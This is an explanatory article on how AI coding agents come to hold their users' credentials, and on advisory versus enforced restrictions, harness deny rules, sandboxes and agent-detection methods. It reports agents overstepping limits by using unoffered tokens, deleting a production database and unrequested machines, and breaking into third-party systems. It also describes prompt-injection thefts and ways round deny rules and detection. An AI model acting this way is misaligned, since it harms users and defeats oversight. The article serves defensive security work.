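# Advisory and enforced restrictions on AI agents' access to credentials

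## How an AI agent comes to hold its user's credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and carries them out through tools. Programmers use agents to write and test code, query databases and put websites online, and they often run them on their own computers under their own accounts. An agent run this way can access whatever its user can, including the user's credentials. A credential is anything that proves authority to a system, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a private key. Some software makers now try to limit this access. Some programs refuse to print secrets when they detect that an agent has started them. Other measures block the agent from reading files that contain credentials, or let it use a credential without seeing it. These measures differ greatly in what they can stop, and the differences are hard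 to judge without knowing how the agent got the credentials.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a person types "deploy this site" into a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The language model usually runs on the provider's servers and can only produce text. Software on the person's machine, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls and applies permission rules. The harness sends the model the request, a description of the available tools and the conversation so far. Together these make up the context window, the text the model can see.

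The model replies with a proposed command. If the site is hosted in Amazon's cloud, this might be `aws s3 sync build s3://example-site`, which would upload a folder named "build". The harness checks the command against its permission rules, may ask the user to approve it, and then passes it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts `aws`, Amazon's command-line tool. That tool looks for a credential in several places, including its environment and a file in the user's home directory, signs the upload with whatever it finds, and prints a list of the files it copied. The harness adds this output to the context window, and the model chooses the next command.

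The upload used the key, but the key never entered the model's context window. If the model had instead proposed `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the file's contents, the key would have entered the context window by the same route. Such a command is credential-revealing because its output contains the credential.

The agent did not have to break into anything because "it runs as you," as *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) puts it. An operating system gives each person a user account. It decides whether a running program, or process, may open a file mainly by the account the process runs under, regardless of who or what chose the action. When one process starts another, the new process runs under the same account unless someone arranges otherwise. Here the terminal started a shell, the shell started the harness, the harness started a second shell, and that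 shell started `aws`, all under the user's account.

A child process also receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named values that a program can read without opening a file. A developer writing as Jaspernoboxdev gives the example of a payment key, `STRIPE_KEY`, set in the user's shell. Claude Code inherits the key and passes it to a program it starts, which passes it to another shell. The user may have set the variable for one program, but every later descendant of the shell also receives it unless a process in between removes it.

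Security researchers have long called this arrangement ambient authority. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to agent skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts. A skill running on the user's machine has all the privileges of the process that hosts it, though nobody granted it access to any particular credential.

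### Where the credentials lie

Chen and colleagues sort credentials into nine types, from database connection strings to the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. What someone can do with a copy depends on the type. An API key or access token generally works for whoever presents it, though access tokens often expire within hours. Losing a refresh token is worse than losing an access token, because a program can exchange it for new access tokens as long as the refresh token stays valid. A private key normally stays on the machine, where programs use it to sign data, but a copy of an unprotected key file works just as well elsewhere.

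| Place | Example | How an agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | `STRIPE_KEY`, set in the user's shell | Inherits a copy; the command `env` prints them all |
| `.env` files | A database password in the project folder | Opens the file like any other file in the project |
| Configuration files in the home directory | `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.ssh/`, `~/.npmrc` | Opens them under the user's account |
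| The system keychain | Passwords and tokens that programs have saved | Runs a program that may read the entry, sometimes after a prompt to the user |
| A tool's logged-in session | A command-line tool the user signed in to this morning | Runs the tool, without needing to see a secret |

Programmers adopted the `.env` file, which is plain text, because it keeps keys out of their source code, but a program that reads the whole folder can still read them. The keychain encrypts its entries, which helps a lot if someone steals the laptop, but programs must still be able to fetch those entries while the user is logged in.

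Credentials also end up in places where nobody meant to put them. In *I leaked my GH token to Claude*, Svn describes finding a GitHub token in the shell history after a debugging session in which Claude Code had access to the terminal's output. The token was left over from an earlier manual test. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes malware that checks more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, which gives a fair idea of how many such places an ordinary machine has.

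Once an agent has access to credentials, three things can go wrong. The agent may accidentally expose a credential in a transcript or a log. It may use a credential nobody offered it in order to finish its task. Or someone may try to steal a credential, using text that misdirects the agent or malicious software. A restriction that addresses one of these problems may not address the others.

### Accidental exposure

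*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar in November, reports that an AI coding assistant leaked live passwords during a routine code review when it failed to find its configuration file and read out the computer's variables instead. The headline refers to production passwords and human-resources tokens, and to an assistant that read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

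The mechanism is believable. A programmer looking for a missing setting might also type `env`, and on most developers' machines the output would contain something that should stay private. The report's origin is less clear. TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer, a company that sells network security to businesses, and with "NordLayer AI Scout", which suggests the account came from a vendor. No first-hand report has surfaced with the commands, the logs or the place where the passwords ended up. The assistant's "confession" is also weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its own conduct is more generated text rather than a record of what it did. The incident illustrates how an agent could expose credentials, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

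Chen and colleagues sampled 17,022 agent skills from a public marketplace, searched their code for secrets, and ran suspicious ones in an isolated environment with fake credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills. Of the 1,371 issues they classed as vulnerabilities, 1,007 came from debugging statements, which programmers add to print values while checking how their code runs. These statements used to print to the programmer's own screen, but when an agent runs the code, the harness captures the output and puts it in the agent's context window.

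Telling an agent to be careful with credentials doesn't reliably protect them. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) planted realistic fake secrets in six open-source projects, gave Codex and Claude Code various tasks, and logged everything they sent to their providers. When the task was to help set up the project, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. When the prompt forbade opening the `.env` file, agents still sometimes opened it partway through the work. Roleke sells a product that filters secrets out of this traffic. The models tested are more than a year old, so the rates may no longer hold, but secrets still pass from the file to the context window and then to the provider.

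When an agent reads its user's key, the key can leak even if the agent does nothing with it, because copies end up in places the user doesn't control. *6 Ways AI Agents Leak Your Secrets* describes Claude Code printing a full web request, including a live Stripe key, while debugging a payment problem. The key went into the conversation, the provider's servers and the terminal's scrollback. Prismor's *TrapDoor* describes keys stored unencrypted on the user's side, in session logs that agents keep in hidden folders. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reported that other keys had reached public repositories through saved approvals and committed transcripts.

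An agent can also copy a key from its context window into the files it writes. If it reads `.env` to learn a key's name, it sees the value too, and Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* points out that the value can then end up in a configuration file, a test or a commit. Docker cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the rate for public GitHub as a whole. That is consistent with agents copying keys in this way, although people who rely on agents may also be less careful to begin with.

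A secret enters the context window without producing an error or a log entry, according to Auth0's *Want AI agents that don't spill secrets?* Scanners, the usual safeguard, can also miss a leak because they examine files in repositories, while an agent may leak a secret through temporary output that is never scanned. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies this gap in existing defences.

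The most direct evidence that such copies reach strangers comes from the security firm Dragos. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique web addresses and canary tokens, which are decoy credentials that alert their owner when somebody tries them. Third parties visited the addresses and used the decoy Amazon credentials. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers, and of unauthorized access to customers' prompts by companies that supply models through marketplaces. This does not implicate every provider, but a user cannot check which copies of a prompt exist or who has read them, so the safe course is to treat any credential in a prompt as public and replace it. People are slow to do so even when the leak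 is public. Sonar cites a median of 94 days to deal with a secret exposed in a public repository.

### Using a credential nobody offered

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of a company named PocketOS. It had been assigned a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. According to PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched the workspace for usable tokens and found one in a file unrelated to the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the volume also held the backup. The paper calls agents "overeager" when they do damage through steps that make sense for the goal but that the user never authorized.

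The damage came from what the token permitted; no attacker took part, and secrecy mattered little. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) notes that a company may give an agent its own limited identity and still leave keys in files, logs and command-line sessions that let it act as somebody else. An agent can also use a credential without seeing it. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent that needed details of the company's Amazon environment. The engineer had already signed in to the command-line tool, so the agent used that session. A rule against printing secrets would not have prevented this. The story comes from a customer of HYPR, which sells a product for this problem.

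How often agents take credentials they find depends heavily on the set-up. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model play the user and the tools as the agent continued. The agent had to submit some code, but its own credential failed, and a named colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Three recent models took the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 sessions out of 100, DeepSeek V4 Pro most often.

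*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports a far higher rate. In 106 trials, a restricted agent's tool output happened to contain an administrator's credential, and in 24 of them the agent used it, nearly always after the database had refused a request under the agent's own identity. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, account for all 24 cases, and 18 came from a single task that the agent's own account could not perform at all. The rate also covers only trials in which the credential appeared in the agent's tool output, whereas Lim and Neo count every session, so the two rates don't really conflict. In both experiments, the incentive to use another credential arises when the agent's own is refused for a task and the other one works.

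An agent can also expose credentials the user didn't offer it and use them in the same run. In July 2026 a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity complained, in *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, that it had exposed local tokens and then used them to make real requests to the messaging service Telegram, including attempts to message several chats. This is one person's account, but one would expect this order of events once a working token is in the context window.

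### Deliberate theft

An agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, such as web pages, bug reports and other people's code. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in that text to get the agent to follow them. This works because the text enters the same context window as the user's request, and no model always tells the two apart.

OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University put a malicious instruction in the title of a proposed code change on GitHub. Anthropic's automated security reviewer read the title and posted its own API key in a public comment, and the same trick worked on agents from Google and GitHub. Credentials on a developer's machine can be stolen the same way. In a test Heaton describes, the firm Adversa AI had GitHub's Copilot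 command-line agent read a single web page while running without confirmation prompts, and 28 seconds later the contents of a file of production secrets reached Adversa's server. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refused, but with automatic model selection the user doesn't see which model is running. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, saying that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

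A thief would sometimes not need a prompt injection to get credentials from an agent. *Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes a test at the identity company Okta in which a mock web form asked an agent for an email address, and the agent entered all its stored credentials, including a password and a GitHub token. The agent ran on an "uncensored" model, so the result is weak evidence about mainstream products. It still suggests that accidental disclosure differs little from theft, because the form's owner gets the password either way.

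Malware can also use the agent directly. In the "s1ngularity" attack of August 2025, malware looked for AI agents installed on the victim's machine and prompted them to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the result as a discovery tool that adapts to each machine. Such malware already runs under the user's account and can open the same files itself, so using the agent mainly saves the attackers from writing the search code.

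## What makes a restriction advisory or enforced

An advisory restriction holds only while the restricted party cooperates. An enforced restriction holds without cooperation because a stated attacker can neither change the mechanism that applies it nor bypass it. Whether a restriction on an agent works depends on whom it has to stop. For example, a thief looks for ways around a rule against putting keys in logs, while a programmer who leaves one there by accident does not. The definition of an enforced restriction includes the attacker because no restriction stops everyone. A file that one program cannot open may be accessible to another program with administrator rights.

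### Three tests

Three questions usually settle which kind a restriction is:

1. Who decides whether the action goes ahead?
2. Can the restricted party change that decision, or the information it rests on?
3. Does another route lead to the same credential?

Security engineers asked similar questions long before AI agents existed. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, considered how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks whether a program's user has permission each time the program tries to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor should be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

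*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, sets out the general principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object so that no program can avoid the check. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. That is a problem on a personal computer, where the operating system normally treats an agent's request to open a file just like the user's own.

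Anderson required a monitor small enough to test completely. Nobody can test a language model completely, so a rule that a model interprets falls short of this standard however well the model behaves on average. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, goes further, arguing that one unpredictable component cannot be a trustworthy control on another. This is too strong if it means that such a control is useless. A fallible check can still catch many mistakes, though it can't provide the assurance Anderson wanted.

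### One rule in five places

Suppose a developer has a deploy token, a credential that lets a command-line tool named `deploy` publish a website. The token is stored in `~/.deploy/token`, and the command `deploy token` prints it. The developer wants a coding agent to publish the site without printing the token. The rule "do not print the deploy token" could go in any of five places.

| Where the rule is | Who decides | Can the agent change the decision or its inputs? | Does another route lead to the token? |
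|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction file | The model | Yes, the decision is the agent's own | Yes, every route stays open |
| A refusal in the tool | The code of `deploy` | Often, because the agent starts the tool | Yes, the file |
| A harness deny rule | The harness | Sometimes, through the settings files | Yes, a script that opens the file |
| An operating-system restriction on the file | The operating system | Not without administrator rights, if another account owns the file | Only if a copy exists elsewhere |
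| A refusal by the remote server | The hosting company's server | No | Yes, if the token is also on the machine |

The easiest place to put a restriction is an instruction file. Claude Code reads a text file named `CLAUDE.md` and puts it in the model's context window. According to Anthropic's documentation, the instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The model's response to an instruction about a token also depends on everything else in its context window, so a prompt injection can influence it.

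If `deploy token` refuses to run for agents, ordinary code makes the decision, and no wording can change it. But the agent starts that code and chooses its arguments and environment variables. If `deploy` recognises agents by a variable, an agent can run it without that variable. The token file is also still there, and the agent may be able to read it directly. The refusal works against an agent that runs `deploy token` while debugging and doesn't try to get around the refusal, which may well be the most common case.

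In Claude Code, the developer could block the command with the harness deny rule `Bash(deploy token *)` and the file with `Read(~/.deploy/**)`. Claude Code checks each proposed tool call against its deny rules, then against rules that require asking the user, then against allow rules, and the model cannot influence these checks. The first match decides the outcome, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and applies a deny rule if any part matches. It also follows a symbolic link to the file the link points to.

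An agent can still get around the two rules. According to Anthropic, a `Read` rule covers the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. This gap is hard to close because `deploy` also opens the file itself and has to keep working. Anthropic writes that the command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". A security boundary is a separation that its maker commits to defending against deliberate attack. Command filters in general share this weakness because there are many ways to write the same command.

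The developer can close more routes by denying a whole tool. A rule that names only `Bash` removes the shell from the model's context window, so the model can't use it to run a script or `deploy`.

Deny rules are also stored in settings files, and the agent usually runs under the account that owns those files. Claude Code ordinarily requests approval before writing to its own settings folder, but not in the mode that bypasses permissions. Organizations can use managed settings, which override the user's. A guide from the University of Vermont calls a managed deny rule "absolute" because users cannot allow the action again. The Python script can still get around such a rule, however. Anthropic notes that on a machine with neither managed settings nor a business login, an add-on called a mod can even approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

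Whether an operating-system restriction is enforced depends largely on who owns the file. A developer might first try `chmod 000`, which removes everyone's permission to open the token file. This doesn't enforce the restriction, because the developer's account still owns the file and any program running under that account can restore the permission. If another account owns the file, the operating system stops every program running under the developer's account from reading it. That includes `deploy`, so someone has to arrange for publishing to run under the other account.

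A sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process and its children can reach, gets a similar result without a second account. Claude Code's own sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in `Read` tool, as the University of Vermont points out, so the deny rule is still needed for `Read`. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths from its deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so the Python script fails too. `deploy` also fails unless the user exempts it.

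The remote server is the only place where the agent can't change a restriction. Many hosting services show a token only once, when the user creates it, and nothing on the developer's machine can make them show it again. This doesn't stop the agent from reading the copy in `~/.deploy/token`, though. A server protects more when it limits what the token can do, because that limit applies to every copy.

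### Enforced against whom

Whether a restriction is advisory or enforced can depend on the attacker. The deny rule on `deploy token` is enforced against an agent whose only mistake is to run that command in the usual form. It is advisory against a same-account attacker, which can write the script. A same-account attacker is a program, or an agent acting on hostile instructions, that deliberately seeks a credential and runs under the user's own account without administrator rights. Moving the file to another account stops this attacker but not someone with administrator rights.

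Few developers specify the attacks their restrictions are meant to stop as plainly as Uppala (2026) does in *Prompts Don't Protect*. Uppala built a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools and shows the agent only the tools its role permits. The proxy checks permissions again when the agent calls a tool, in case the model names one that was withheld. It is meant to keep an agent from using tools outside its role, even under prompt injection. It does not protect against someone who has stolen the key that signs the agents' identities or tampered with the list of tools, or against an agent that passes the job to another agent with wider permissions. Because these exclusions are stated, a buyer can check whether "enforced" covers the attack they are worried about.

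### How many written rules have a control behind them

Instruction files are the easiest place to put a rule. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how often a firmer mechanism was available. Yan searched GitHub on August 14 for files named `CLAUDE.md`, examined 647 repositories and kept 481 after filtering out copies of other projects, very short files and files that were mostly not in English. A simple program then extracted every line or sentence with a rule word such as "must", "never" or "do not", which produced 4,661 candidates.

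For each candidate rule, a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether breaking it could cause a security or privacy harm, and 870 candidates met that standard. The model also judged whether Claude Code already had a built-in control that could apply the rule without extra code. The control had to cover the whole rule: the action, its target, any condition, and whoever had to approve it. A control that also blocked many safe actions did not count. Hooks, which are code that the harness runs before or after a tool call and that can block it, did not count either, mainly because the developer has to write them.

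In Claude Code, a deny rule can enforce the instruction "Do not run rails credentials" by matching that command, which belongs to Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Code has no equivalent control for "Never commit secrets or tokens", because its controls can recognise a command or a file path, but they don't check the contents of a commit for secrets. A separate scanner could do so. Both instructions are ordinary sentences, so a developer who reads them in the same file can't tell that Claude Code has a control for only one of them.

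The model found a matching control for 144 of the 870 rules, or 16.6%. Yan then had two security practitioners label 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's. One of them arrived at 14.3% using a loose standard, which required only that a control target the right command or path. After the two settled their disagreements, the estimate under the strictest standard was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). Yan therefore reports a range of about 4 to 16%.

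The drop from 16.6 to 4.4% comes mostly from two errors by the model. Human checking confirmed only 35% of the 144 matches it claimed, or about 50. The model also missed about a third of the security rules among the candidates, so the true total was nearer 1,160 than 870, and 50 out of 1,160 is a little over 4%. Its usual mistake was to see a command that a rule could block and ignore the condition attached to it. For example, a deny rule can't enforce an instruction to run `npm publish`, which releases a software package, only when making a release, because the rule would block the command every time.

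The low figure looks reliable for the rules Yan collected, but the collection is incomplete. In 50 files that a practitioner read in full, the rule-word search had found 63 of 95 security rules (66.3%), and the missed rules may have controls at a different rate. The files are also not a random sample, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results and ranks them by relevance. More than half of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's mark of interest from other users. When Yan ran the same model on a second collection of files, it found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but no human checked those labels.

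Yan did not test whether anything was protected or whether models followed the written rules. A scanner may back a rule that has no built-in control, and developers may not have switched on the controls that do exist. A matching control also does not necessarily stop an attacker. A deny rule blocks `rails credentials`, but a few lines of Ruby in the same project could print the same secrets. The share of rules that Claude Code could enforce against an attacker using the same account is probably well below 4.4%, because 92% of the matches the model reported relied on deny or ask rules and only five relied on the sandbox.

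### How far models obey written limits

If so few rules are backed by a control, much depends on whether models follow the instructions in the files. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about scope raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0 to 17.1%. Yan took the figure from a review, Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), but it originally comes from *Overeager Coding Agents*.

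The original experiment used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included a short block stating what the user had consented to. The agent was Claude Code running GLM-4.6, a non-Anthropic model. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the overstepping rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. The researchers had picked these scenarios by hand, and when they varied several other features of the tasks at once, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The harness made a larger difference than the wording. In a set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a harness that stops to ask before it continues.

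For benign tasks, the 17.1% is better evidence that agents follow restrictions than that they are unruly, because the agents mostly kept to the limit once somebody had written it down.

A more recent experiment supports this reading. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks each, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests left some limits unstated, and 91 of the 384 runs ended with changes outside the permitted scope. They then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and component. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an action outside the scope. If the runs were independent, the true share of runs with such a proposal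 could still be as high as about 0.8%.

Of the 143 earlier out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read from its tools, so most of them weren't disobedience. However, the experiment tested the written rules under favorable conditions. Yang and colleagues derived them from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, and nobody was trying to persuade the agents to break them.

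The same experiment tested permission checkers, which are separate models that approve or block an agent's actions so the user doesn't have to. Even with the scope stated, the checkers approved 8 to 26% of the out-of-scope actions researchers replayed to them. In one run, Codex's checker rated 76 of 84 such actions as poorly authorized and still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A deny rule that recognised those actions would have blocked all of them, so moving the decision out of the agent helps less if another model makes it than if such a rule does.

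Models obey a restriction less often when the task gives them a reason to break it. Uppala gave three models 200 tasks in which the best-fitting tool was forbidden. In one, a speaker claiming to be the chief financial officer asked an analytics agent to override the access controls for an urgent refund. The prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade the rest, but Llama 3.1 8B still chose a forbidden tool in 4.0% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B in 37.0%. When the proxy removed the forbidden tools, the rate was zero for every model because none could choose them.

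These percentages probably overstate the problem for current agents. The models are small or about a year old, and the set-up forced them to call a tool, so they could not decline. In a separate run where declining was possible, Haiku made no tool call for 99 of 100 requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy. But even the best of the three rates would be poor protection against an attacker who can retry. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

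Reports from real use are rarer, but developers have recorded a few. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a remote job that could not read its files in the cloud. The model GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the work running but had not authorized it to find and move credentials. In another case, the user authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code.

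OpenAI found that Sol took such seriously misaligned actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely, and suspects that greater persistence is part of the reason. OpenAI reports that the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

Two incidents during tests of hacking ability also involved credentials that nobody had given the model. According to OpenAI, Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public, in a test that had not told the agents how they could use the open internet. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems. In one, SecurityWeek reports, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a third party's system for part of the exercise, found a password on it, and used the password to gain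 administrator access. These cases show that a developer can't count on a model to infer unwritten limits, though they are weak evidence of whether a model would obey a clear rule.

### What an advisory rule is worth

An advisory restriction takes a minute to write in an instruction file, and it can express rules that no built-in control can, such as "never commit secrets". It can also make the agent better at its job. When Yang and colleagues stated the scope, the share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Enforced rules are less precise. A deny rule on all `aws` commands also blocks the harmless ones, and a developer may switch the rule off if it stops the agent from working. Many leaks begin with a debugging command or a missing setting rather than theft, so an advisory rule can prevent a lot of harm if it stops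 most honest mistakes.

The main objection to advisory rules is that people mistake them for protection. Faulty code usually produces an error message or a failed test, but a programmer who writes a security rule in `CLAUDE.md` gets no response, which is why Yan calls the file a "write-only" channel. Harness rules can mislead people too. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of teaching slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that a deny rule on `rm -rf` means an agent can never delete a user's files. Few developers seem to use more than written instructions. Madatha found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 public agent configuration files declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that set up automated jobs on GitHub, though the count comes from a fragile program that found only 31 genuine cases.

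False assurance is harmful when it changes what people leave within the agent's reach. A developer who believes that "do not print the deploy token" is enforced may keep a token on the laptop that can also delete the production site, and may give the agent web access without considering the risk. Yan suggests that harnesses show beside each written rule whether a control backs it, and label rules without one as advisory. Until they do, developers have to apply the tests themselves. It still makes sense to write the rule, but to choose which tokens to keep on the machine as if the rule didn't exist.

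## How software detects that an agent is running it

To refuse agents but still work for people, `deploy token` has to tell which of them started it. Both normally use the same account, so programs rely on agent detection, which tries to work this out from the program's surroundings. Programs use environment variables, the absence of a terminal, files typical of a hosted agent, and the names of the processes that led to the call. How far to trust each signal depends largely on who controls it.

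### Environment variables

Most harnesses set an identifying environment variable for each command they run. Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE` to 1, Cursor sets `CURSOR_AGENT`, Google's Gemini CLI sets `GEMINI_CLI`, and Codex sets several variables, including `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. Child processes inherit these variables, so a tool several levels below the harness can still read them. Fuchsia (2026), Google's operating-system project, has a simple detector in its developer tools, which reports an agent if any variable on a built-in list has a value.

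The harness sets the marker variable, but any process between the harness and the tool can change or remove it, and so can the agent when it writes the command. A person can also set the variable by hand. The variable is useful mainly because people and agents rarely have a reason to interfere with it.

Each harness chose its own variable names, so detectors need long lists. In January 2026, ianlet's *Proposal*, posted on the issue tracker of AGENTS.md, a shared format for agent instruction files, suggested that every agent set `AGENT=1`. The idea was modeled on `CI=true`, which services that build and test code automatically have set for years so that tools can detect that nobody is there to answer a question. The `CI` convention spread as one service after another adopted it, without a standards body. ianlet hoped that coordination would help agents adopt a convention faster, but left open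 whether the name should be `AGENT`, `AI_AGENT` or something else, and whether the variable should cover all automation.

Adoption since then has split between two names. The coding agent Amp already used `AGENT=amp`, and in February the open-source agent Goose added `AGENT=goose`. sw-square (2026) made that change in *feat* after tiring of a shell start-up file that had to check for each agent separately. OpenCode sets `AGENT=1`. But sdairs wrote in *is-ai-agent for Rust* that only a few of the smaller open-source agents seemed to have adopted the variable.

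The hosting company Vercel was meanwhile promoting `AI_AGENT`, which more of the large products have adopted. According to sdairs's library, *is-ai-agent*, both Claude Code and the Copilot agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code set it, but they format it differently. Claude Code's value includes a version number, as in `claude-code_2-1-201_agent`, so a detector that compares whole names will not recognise it. Several libraries now read both variables and still keep a list of the older markers.

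Some harnesses also carry another harness's markers. According to *is-ai-agent*, Amp sets `CLAUDECODE` for compatibility, and two agents built from Gemini CLI's code inherited `GEMINI_CLI=1`. The library checks for these agents first. *CodingAgentDetector.cs*, part of Microsoft's Aspire tool, instead reports every name that matches. Shared markers affect which agent a tool reports, but not whether it reports one.

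### A missing terminal, and the files of a hosted agent

A program can check whether its output goes to a terminal or to a file or another program. Agent harnesses often capture a command's output, so the command has no terminal to write to, and some frameworks for building command-line tools treat every call without a terminal as an agent's. Whoever starts the program controls this signal. A person who types `deploy list > sites.txt` sends the output to a file instead of the terminal, and a scheduled job never has a terminal.

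Checking for a terminal also misses some agents. According to *CodingAgentDetector.cs*, Copilot in VS Code runs its commands in terminals, so a tool that looks only for a terminal would find one and miss the agent. GitHub's command-line tool has separate fields in its usage data for the agent and for whether there was a terminal.

Hosted agents run on machines that their providers prepare, and those machines have recognisable features. *is-ai-agent* detects Cognition's agent Devin by looking for the path `/opt/.devin`. *detect-coding-agent* recognises Google's agent Jules by the user name `swebot` and the home folder `/home/jules`. Providers could change these features at any time. The features also identify the machine rather than the caller, so a check for them would classify a person logged in to a Devin machine as an agent. They are normally absent from users' own computers, where most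 of the credentials at issue are kept.

### The names of ancestor processes

Every process except the first has a parent, so a detector can also trace a call back towards the program that began it. NoxKey's *How We Built Process-Tree Agent Detection* describes such a check in detail. NoxKey is a program for macOS that stores secrets in the system keychain and gives them to other programs on request. Agents that connect through NoxKey's own tool interface identify themselves. The process check is for everything else, such as a build script that requests a key through the shell. It works as follows:

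1. A program connects to NoxKey's socket, a channel between processes on the same machine, and requests a secret.
2. NoxKey gets the caller's process number from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through an option named `LOCAL_PEERPID`. The caller doesn't supply the number and can't lie about it.
3. NoxKey looks up the name of that process and checks whether it contains any of nine fragments: "claude", "cursor", "codex", "windsurf", "copilot", "cody", "aider", "continue" or "tabby". Capital letters make no difference.
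4. If the name contains none of them, NoxKey moves to the parent process and repeats the comparison.
5. The climb ends with a positive result at the first match. It ends with a negative result at process 1, from which all the others descend, or after 20 levels.

Suppose `deploy.sh` requests a payment key. If Claude Code ran the script, the software follows the chain of parent processes from `deploy.sh` to the shell `zsh`, then to `node`, then to `claude`, where it finds a match. If a person ran it, the chain goes from `deploy.sh` to `zsh` to `Terminal.app` and reaches process 1 without a match. In the first case, the part of Claude Code that runs commands appears only as `node`, the name of a general-purpose program for running JavaScript, so the match depends on the process above it being named `claude`.

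NoxKey also treats the caller as a person if it cannot read a process's name or find its parent at any step up the process tree. This is convenient for users, but a check meant to keep agents out would normally treat the caller as an agent after such a failure.

NoxKey's check is fast enough to run on every request. Over 500 calls, NoxKey measured an average of 0.8 milliseconds and a worst case of 1.6. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, added detection to its command-line tool in *feat(telemetry): add agent detection tag for AI coding tools* (betegon, 2026). The tool reads environment variables first. If none matches, it climbs up to five levels of the process tree in the background to avoid delaying the user, and it may miss commands that finish within 50 milliseconds. A missed label in usage data does little harm, but a tool deciding whether to release a secret has to wait for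 the result.

NoxKey also says that its detection catches 95% of real agent access through the shell. Its timings come from a stated number of calls, but no published measurement supports the 95%. NoxKey describes no sample of sessions and doesn't say which agents it tried, so the figure is best read as a guess. Even if it were right on average, it would tell an individual user little, because an agent whose name isn't on NoxKey's list goes undetected every time. NoxKey and Sentry each look for nine names, and only four appear on both lists: "claude", "cursor", "codex" and "windsurf". Goose is on Sentry's list but not NoxKey's, so only Sentry can recognise it as the ancestor of a script.

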